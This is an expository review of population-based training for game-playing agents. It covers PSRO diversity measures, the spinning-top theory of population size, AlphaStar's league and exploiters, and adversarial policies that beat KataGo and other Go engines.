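Two policies can differ in what they do or in how they score against opponents. Liu, Jia and colleagues call these behavioural diversity and response diversity in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021). One wrong turn in a maze may change the result completely while barely changing the behaviour. Conversely, two chess players may choose different openings and score the same against every opponent.

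Liu and colleagues measure response diversity as the distance from a new policy's payoff profile to the existing gamescape. For behavioural diversity, they compare how often the old and new policies reach each situation and take each action there. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation in a large game, so they train a network to predict the outputs of a second, random network on familiar situations and actions. The trained network predicts poorly on unfamiliar ones, and the new policy receives a bonus for producing them.

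They tested both bonuses in a game where each player picks a point on a plane with several hills, and a good strategy has to cover all the hills. The figures below are exploitability multiplied by 100.

| Method | Exploitability × 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | 54.66 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 13.21 |
| Pipeline PSRO with response diversity | 13.77 |
| Pipeline PSRO with behavioural diversity | 41.13 |
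| Pipeline PSRO with both | 13.26 |

The combined bonus produced the most varied exploration but did not reduce exploitability, and the behavioural bonus alone tripled exploitability. Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong measure here because it measures only the one mixture computed from the payoff table. Suppose one player has rock, paper and scissors, and the other has only rock. The solution for the first player is to play only paper, which loses to scissors, even though an even mixture of the same three moves would be unbeatable.

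They therefore propose population effectivity, the payoff that the population's best mixture can guarantee against any opponent. By this measure, the population with the behavioural bonus was about as good as the one without it, so the harm came mostly from the choice of mixture. The combined bonus gave a small improvement, from −12.51 to −12.18 (again multiplied by 100) against the strongest opponent tested. A developer who has to deploy one mixture still needs to know how exploitable that mixture is.

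The combined method also had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents in Google Research Football, a simulated 11-a-side game, and won about 60% of matches against the other methods. Exploitability was too hard to estimate in this game, so these results cover only average performance.

### Why a larger gamescape may not help

In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to enlarging the gamescape as a goal. They prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for a less exploitable population. Their counterexample gives one player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which also beats the ordinary version of itself instead of drawing with it.

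This player already has ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and is choosing between two additions. The opponent's population so far contains only rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The last column shows the payoff against scissors, which the opponent has not yet tried.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
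| Improved rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Improved paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half improved rock | +1/2 | −1 | +1 |

Improved scissors gets the same results against rock and paper as ordinary scissors, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged. Adding the half-and-half policy enlarges the gamescape because its profile of results is new. A learner that selects policies to enlarge the gamescape would choose the half-and-half policy.

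That choice is useless, because improved rock does at least as well against every opponent. The best mixture of the population still guarantees only 1/5 of a point per game once the opponent can also play scissors. With improved scissors, an even mixture of the three improved moves guarantees 1/3. The gamescape does not show this difference because it includes only results against opponents already in the population, so it cannot reveal a blind spot they all share.

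Yao and colleagues measure the policies themselves instead. A population's policy hull is the set of all policies it can produce by mixing its members. Its population exploitability is the exploitability of the least exploitable policy in the hull. This measure is closely related to Liu and colleagues' population effectivity. Enlarging the hull adds policies without removing any, so population exploitability cannot rise. It reaches zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium.

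Enlarging the hull may not help either. In the example, adding the half-and-half policy enlarges the hull because the population could not play ordinary rock before, but the guaranteed payoff stays at 1/5. Best responses also enlarge the hull, so ordinary PSRO has the same long-run guarantee without an extra diversity bonus. Evidence that the bonus helps therefore has to come from experiments.

The method of Yao and colleagues trains each new policy to maximise

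payoff against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance to the nearest policy in the hull.

The distance compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action, averaged over the situations that arise in play. A policy can therefore receive the bonus for acting differently from another policy even if both get the same results against every current opponent.

The method had lower exploitability than the competing methods on the AlphaStar table and in Leduc poker. In a version of the card game Goofspiel too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, it won 57.8% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against rectified PSRO. Including the bonus usually helped, but the best value of λ varied from game to game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. In a new game, a developer would have to find it by trial, using a measure of exploitability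 that is rarely available for large games.

Work on PSRO in 2026 has also examined how to generate new policies for the population. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* addresses how much play the best responses require, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can interpret. Language models might produce strategies that reinforcement learning would not find, although policies from a single language model could all have the same gaps.

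### How large a population has to be

A diversity measure can help choose the next policy, but it does not determine how many are enough. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, relate that number to the shape of the game. They arrange strategies by skill from bottom to top, and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because the worst strategies lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because many styles of play counter one another. The shape narrows again near the top, where skill matters more than style.

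In the simplest version, strategies fall into separate layers. Every strategy in a stronger layer beats every strategy in a weaker one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From weakest to strongest, the layers get larger and then smaller. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a new policy that beats every current member.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. Once the population has passed the widest layer, it needs to be only as large as the strongest layer it has reached. A policy that beats every member cannot come from a layer below the strongest member's. If the population contains that whole layer, the new policy cannot come from there either, because it would have to beat itself. It must therefore come from a stronger layer.

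A smaller population is sometimes enough. No move in rock-paper-scissors beats both rock and paper, so a new policy that has to beat both must come from outside that layer.

Because real games do not divide so neatly, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into Nash clusters. They find the equilibrium of the whole payoff table, put the strategies it uses into the strongest cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. If a population includes a whole cluster, any policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. When the cluster formed, its equilibrium mixture at least drew with every strategy still in the table. A policy that beats every member would beat that mixture, so it must have been removed earlier.

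The widest part of a real game can be far too large for any population to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues show that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player can signal a number of about 1,000 bits through the order in which it places its opening stones on its own half of the board. Each strategy then reads the opponent's number and follows a fixed list that specifies whether to play to win or to lose against it, so the results can form any pattern, including one long cycle. Since a cycle cannot cross layers, a layered model of Go would need a layer of at least 2^1000 strategies.

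No sensible player would use such strategies. Training can also start above the widest part, for example by imitating human games or using search to choose moves. The population has to cover only the narrower region above its starting point. This may be why modest populations work in practice, but the size of that region is unknown for any large game.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on tables of results between sampled strategies, usually about 1,000 per game. Most of the strategies came from search programs with different strengths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. The simulated population started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies. Populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategies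 in almost every experiment. No population size was enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

Nine real games, including Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II, had roughly the predicted shape. Colonel Blotto did not, because stronger play there requires mixing more and more strategies. But the samples contain only strategies that the chosen programs produce, so the top may look narrow because they leave out strategies that would widen it. KataGo later lost to an attacker that is weak against other opponents, which suggests that cycles can occur well above human strength.

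### The test on human chess games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, since programs' strategies may differ from people's. They turned records of more than a billion games from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, into payoff tables and used players' ratings to represent skill. They measured non-transitivity at each rating level by the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles like rock-paper-scissors.

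Both measures were highest among mid-rated players and fell towards the weakest and strongest. They peaked at the most common ratings, between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold players back there, because learning to beat one style can make a player worse against another, and they recommend studying a wider variety of openings. The overlap with the most common ratings is weak evidence for their explanation, because Lichess starts new players at 1500, so ratings would cluster there even without cycles.

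In simulated training on the chess data with populations of different sizes, performance again improved sharply once the population was large enough. This supports the link between population size and cycles at human skill levels. Human games provide no evidence about the strategies available above those levels, where the strongest chess and Go engines play.

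## League training in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only what their own units can see. The AI laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it against a population of opponents called a league. The method, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), resembles PSRO, but a fixed rule, rather than the equilibrium of a payoff table, chooses each opponent, and twelve agents learn at the same time.

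Each player controls one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of decisions, each with roughly 10^26 options.

### Starting from human games

Trial and error rarely finds a new strategy in a game as large as StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will win less often when it first builds aircraft, so reinforcement learning discourages building them before the agent learns to use them well.

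Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training a network to imitate people. It learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Every agent in the league starts as a copy of this network. During reinforcement learning, an agent is penalized when its choices drift from the imitation network's. In some games, a main agent also receives a summary of a strategy from a human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and is rewarded for following it. This keeps the agent practising human strategies that it might otherwise abandon.

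### Main agents and exploiters

For each race, the league trains one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, it adds a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent, which Vinyals and colleagues call a player.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Restart from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and past main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
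| Main exploiter | Current main agents; if it wins less than 20% of games, their past versions half the time | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability each time a copy joins |

The main agents are the ones meant for use. A main exploiter only has to beat them, so it can adopt a strategy that would lose to every other player. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents keep playing against that strategy until they can beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Restarting an exploiter makes it search for another weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one.

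Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. The league grew to almost 900 players.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The equal weights of fictitious play waste many games on opponents the agent already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(wB) / Σ f(wC),

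where wB is the share of games that A wins against B, and the sum covers every candidate opponent C. The usual weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, which favours opponents that beat A. A larger p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of similar strength, because an agent that always loses learns little.

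Suppose A wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Dividing each weight by 1.4 gives the probabilities in the third column.

| A's win rate | Equal weights | (1 − w), p = 1 | (1 − w)², p = 2 | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

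The rule matters most when one rare strategy beats an otherwise strong agent. If A wins 99% of games against each of 99 opponents but only 10% against one exploiter, equal weighting gives the exploiter 1% of the games. With p = 1, the exploiter gets 48%. The aim is to raise A's worst result rather than its average. Rectified PSRO instead avoided opponents that the agent still lost to.

### What each part contributed

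Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts in shorter training runs, with only Protoss and one map. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which use match results to estimate how likely one player is to beat another. On their scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0 and the strongest built-in opponent they listed is rated 603. The first comparison added exploiters to a league of main agents.

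| League | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is one league's expected result against another when each plays the equilibrium mixture of its members. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only strategies already in the two leagues. The ratings are similarly limited by the choice of test opponents. These included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with exploiters may have benefited from practice against similar opponents.

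The second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. A low figure means the agent has forgotten how to beat an earlier strategy.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
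| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the combined method, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see little reason to keep old opponents. But in its worst matchup against earlier versions of itself, plain self-play lost more than half its games. Prioritising opponents raised the rating by 130 points over weighting them equally but barely changed forgetting, so simply playing against past versions seems to have prevented most of it.

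Human data made the largest difference to the ratings. Without it, the agent reached a rating of only 149, well below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. The imitation network reached 936 with no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points, for a rating of 1,020. The penalty for drifting from human play raised this to 1,400, and the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Exploiters then added 284 points.

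### Variety from exploiters and from human games

Exploiters produced varied opponents because they tried many combinations of units during training, while the main agents changed more gradually. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the results of Protoss games, requiring each player in a cycle to beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the gap arose because the league contained more exploiters than main agents. Still, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so most of the non-transitivity came from the exploiters.

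Much of this variety originated in human play, however. An exploiter that restarts goes back to the imitation network, so its first strategies are human ones. The experiments did not include a league with exploiters but no human data, so it is unclear how many strategies exploiters would have found by themselves. The 284-point gain from exploiters was measured after human data had been added, and might have been larger or smaller without it.

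Vinyals and colleagues also used human games to create held-out opponents. They trained 17 validation agents in a separate run without exploiters, each to follow a chosen strategy such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents beat more of these strategies as league training went on, which suggests that their learning carried over to opponents outside the league. But the validation agents used the same kind of network and learning method as the league, and they had not trained to beat the finished agents.

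### Results against human players

The final agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under limits on speed and field of view that a professional player had approved. They won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. All three were rated in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The imitation network had ranked above 84% of players, and the agents halfway through training above 99.5%, so league training accounts for the improvement from good amateur play to Grandmaster level.

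These opponents did not know that they were playing AlphaStar and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues stopped the midpoint evaluation early because the agents' anonymity had been compromised, and they used several accounts in the final evaluation to make the agents harder to identify. They point out that such games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

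An earlier version had played two professionals in December 2018 and won all ten games. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a game against a different prototype, which had to move a camera around the map as people do. His win is therefore weak evidence that he had learned to exploit the program.

### Reproducing the league with less computing power

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the league at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. The system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at 1/30.

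At this scale, a faithful copy of AlphaStar's league produced little variety. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the exploiters trained between restarts. AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day, after enough training to challenge the main agents. Tencent's system would have needed more than ten days to run the same number of steps. With shorter training, its exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, which never restarted.

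Their solution was to start exploiters from six versions of the imitation network, each trained on a different subset of human games featuring a particular unit or strategy. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. In week-long tests, these exploiters used a wider range of units, and the main agents became stronger than those of the copied league, although the scores of the whole leagues differed only slightly. Human games supplied much of the added variety in this experiment too.

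Han and colleagues also wrote rules to teach the main agent basic counters, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. Late in training, they began to penalise agents for moving too far from their own recent versions, which brought a marked improvement. The full run took 57 days on 144 GPUs, or about 8,200 GPU-days. The resulting agent won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. These scores are not directly comparable with AlphaStar's, because the Master players were not using their usual race and the agent did not have to move a camera.

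A varied league can still train an agent that plays with little variety. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent built the same four kinds of unit in every match against another Zerg player.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, reduced the cost of the exploiters themselves. An ordinary exploiter learns whether its moves were good only when the game ends. Theirs also receives a signal after each move, based on how well the main agent expects to do next:

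reward = game reward − αγ × max over a of Q(s′, a).

Here s′ is the situation after the move, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α sets the weight of the signal. The exploiter therefore receives more reward when the main agent's estimate is low.

Bairamian and colleagues tested this in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, using two graphics processors, no human data and no league exploiters. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of duels against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the ordinary method produced 13. After separate training runs, the main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. It also won 66% and 70% of duels against agents trained with two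 other kinds of exploiter. These results come from the best runs of each method, and the final agents were compared only with one another.

This shows that exploiters can help without human games, at least in a game with 36 actions and one type of fighter. A likely weakness of the extra signal is that it rewards the exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad, whereas a serious blind spot may be a position that the main agent wrongly rates as good. For example, the Go agent that lost by passing too early had predicted a certain win. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the main agent's estimates are often wrong, and they give the signal a weight of only 0.01 in For Honor.

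### Whether the finished agents faced fresh attackers

During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters repeatedly restarted and attacked the current main agents. The exploiters' performance fell over time, and Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. They report no test in which they froze the final agents and trained new attackers against them, so the exploiters' record is the nearest equivalent.

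The decline could also mean that the exploiters had too little time. Each had about a day to find a weakness in an agent that had been training for up to 44 days, and each started from the same imitation network. Han and colleagues let exploiters build on earlier successes, and their exploiters kept up with the main agent throughout training. On the last day, the main agent still lost more often than it won against a few of the newest exploiters. In For Honor, too, exploiters kept succeeding against main agents that had already learned to beat every earlier opponent. A league can therefore stop training while its exploiters are still finding weaknesses.

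Researchers have since attacked other StarCraft II agents. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained their own victim agent, which won more than 94% of games against the built-in opponents. It chose among 165 ready-made combinations of actions, a much simpler task than AlphaStar's. Their attacker learned to increase its own expected reward while reducing the victim's, and won 98% of games. An older method that used only the attacker's reward reached 31%. The result does not directly apply to AlphaStar, which had a different design and far more training, but it shows that beating the built-in opponents is poor evidence of robustness in this game.

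Guo and colleagues also retrained the victim against each attacker. After training against the older attacker, the victim won or drew 87% of games against that attacker but only 4% against the stronger one. After training against the stronger attacker, it won or drew 89% of games against that attacker and 99% against the older one. Training against a weak exploiter may therefore leave an agent almost defenceless against a stronger one, which is a reason to consider the capability of a league's exploiters as well as their number. None of these figures measures performance against a newly trained attacker.

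In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained new attackers against finished StarCraft II agents. They found that agents trained to approach an equilibrium were harder to beat than self-play agents, but they did not test a league. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, included a league, and new attackers beat its league-trained agent about 94% of the time. That league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, so the result doesn't show how often new attackers would beat AlphaStar.

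AlphaStar's record is strong evidence that a league started from human play can produce an agent that beats nearly all the people it faces. It does not show how often the same agent would lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Measuring that would require freezing the final agents and training opponents against them for much longer than a day, from starting points other than the imitation network.

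## An attack on the Go engine KataGo and its transfer to other engines

Researchers froze a finished Go engine and trained new opponents solely to beat it, a test missing from AlphaStar's record. The method came from earlier experiments with simulated robots.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control humanoid and four-legged robots in a physics simulator. Another team had trained these agents by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million timesteps each. The attacking agents trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. They could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

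In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by giving the runner fixed values instead. This masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone is not enough to beat the runner.

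The attack was weaker in other games. A sumo robot loses if it falls, so the attacker could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly with four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies give an attacker fewer joint positions to vary.

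Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first one had, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

These robots were far from expert at their games, so the results left open whether a much stronger agent would have similar weaknesses.

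### How the attack on KataGo works

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go engine. KataGo's neural network suggests moves for any position and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines per move is called the number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more.

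The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go engine has at least this much access. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It played only against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

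The adversary also needed a different kind of search. In self-play, an engine's search assumes that the opponent would choose moves as the engine itself does, which is wrong when the opponent is a different agent. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in an imagined continuation, the adversary's search therefore draws a move from KataGo's own network. On the adversary's turns, it follows the move c with the highest value of

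V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after move c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives that move. N is the number of positions examined from the current one, and n(c) is the number examined after move c. Both counts exclude unfinished positions in which KataGo is to move. The number α sets how much the search explores. The formula favours moves that have worked well so far and promising moves that the search has barely tried.

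This search assumes that KataGo chooses moves without searching ahead, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn the adversary simulates, but against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search would take about 4,096 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues used the simpler version for most of their work.

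A randomly initialized network almost never beats a strong engine, so Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against a curriculum of gradually stronger opponents. The adversary first played early saved versions of KataGo and moved on to the next once it won more than half its games. After it could beat the strongest network without search, the researchers raised that network's search visits in steps, up to 131,072.

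### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, counting both their stones and the empty areas those stones enclose. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the large area KataGo controlled. Human players would remove these stones as dead before counting. Under the rules common in computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones border it, so the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. KataGo needed to capture them but passed instead, and the adversary won by passing too.

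Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make KataGo follow human customs, so it lost under rules it had trained on. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took only 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a second adversary to beat it.

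### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing stones. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

1. The adversary places a small group that looks certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
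3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than a hundred moves.
4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

KataGo could easily escape for much of this time. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the encirclement began at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring as late as move 189. Even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

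David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that its network loses track of where a ring begins. As information passes around the ring, the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In selected positions, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing or moving a stone or two, without changing which groups would live or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated some of these positions very differently. This is some evidence that the ring shape contributes to the error, but it does not show that the network counts liberties more than once.

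Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play gives the network few chances to correct the error. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited the weakness, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

### Win rates and computing cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. The "patched" engine is the one that may not pass early.

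| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are less certain because they come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. A single move with that much search takes more than an hour on a fast home computer.

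More search helped KataGo because it let the engine look ahead to the capture. The expert examined ten positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move. With 1,600 visits it had chosen a wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a correct one in eight. But as the adversary trained against deeper search, it learned to set its trap earlier. KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when it used weaker search, and 8.4 moves before in games it lost with 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

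Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. Most of this computation went to running KataGo's own search late in the curriculum. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo did. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated computation, won 94% of games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits.

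Even with these resources, an attack can succeed only if the engine has a weakness. Before the adversary found the cyclic attack, it won for a time by another method. It left many single stones open to capture around a large KataGo group that was short of liberties, and KataGo failed to detect the danger to the group. This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo therefore had several weaknesses, and the adversary's training had to continue until it found one that search did not correct.

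### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against people to check whether it beat KataGo by being better at Go, and found that it was a weak player. A novice on the team beat it with either colour. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, which may have hurt its play a little.

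The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single skill ranking cannot describe these results, because the adversary would have to rank both above KataGo and below the amateurs KataGo beats.

The spinning top account of Czarnecki and colleagues predicts that such circles become rarer as play gets stronger. Their clustering method can be applied to these three players if we assume that KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 95.7% win rate against KataGo gives it an average payoff of 0.914. The equilibrium puts about 34% of its weight on KataGo, 34% on the adversary and 31% on the amateur. So the method puts all three in one cluster, although KataGo is superhuman and the other two play at or near beginner level.

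The cyclic attack counts against the assumption that a superhuman engine is already near the narrow top of the game. It does not refute the theorem, which concerns what a population can achieve if it covers the widest part of the game. A perfect Go player would never fall for the attack, so the top may well be narrow but lie far above KataGo. Alternatively, the game may stay wide at KataGo's level because of strategies missing from Czarnecki and colleagues' samples. Ratings cannot settle which is true, because they come from games against opponents who do not attempt the attack. In either case, a developer cannot assume that a small population is enough just because its members are superhuman.

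### An earlier attack on a replica of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had already attacked Go agents in a similar way. Their victims were two replicas of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. The replicas differed in how their networks learned to estimate the result of a game. Timbers and colleagues write that their attacker also used the victim's network during its search.

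Both victims ran 800 simulations per move, roughly 800 visits. An attacker trained directly against them won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. When Timbers and colleagues started with victims that ran one simulation and raised the number in steps, the win rate reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves less favourably, as 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. The gain from stepwise training shows how much a test can understate a weakness if the attacker is poorly trained.

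The victim that lost 40% of its games to the attacker won about 77% of its games against the other victim. A developer who chose between the two by head-to-head results would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

Nobody has measured how these replicas compare with human players. Wang and colleagues estimated the replicas' strength in three ways, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman. There is no such doubt about the strength of the victim in their own attack.

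### Transfer to other engines

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the cyclic attack worked on engines the adversary had never played. They chose Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and expected both to be superhuman at the settings used. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

| Attacker | Engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary, no retraining | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | Won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) |
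| Trained adversary, no retraining | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | Won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) |
| Human expert | JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo | Won 14 of 15 games |
| Human expert | KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 visits each | Beat both, no win rate given |
| Other people | KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai | Wins reported, no win rates given |

The human expert was Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, who learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and played without computer help. JBXKata005 was the strongest program available on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

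Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general plan that a person can learn and adapt, rather than one exact sequence of moves. Other people's wins extend the finding to engines the team had not tested, but without a count of failed attempts, they show only that the attack can work on those engines. Pelrine's best-documented result was against JBXKata005, which is another KataGo, so it provides little evidence about engines built separately.

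### What the engines had in common

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo each misjudged the same unusual shape badly enough to lose to a human, even though they came from different developers and had separate code and training games. Someone choosing a varied group of Go engines might well have included all three.

All three engines also learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, with similar neural networks and the same basic kind of search. The transfer results don't show which of these similarities explains the shared weakness. The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because Tseng and colleagues' engine, which used a different type, lost to the same class of attack.

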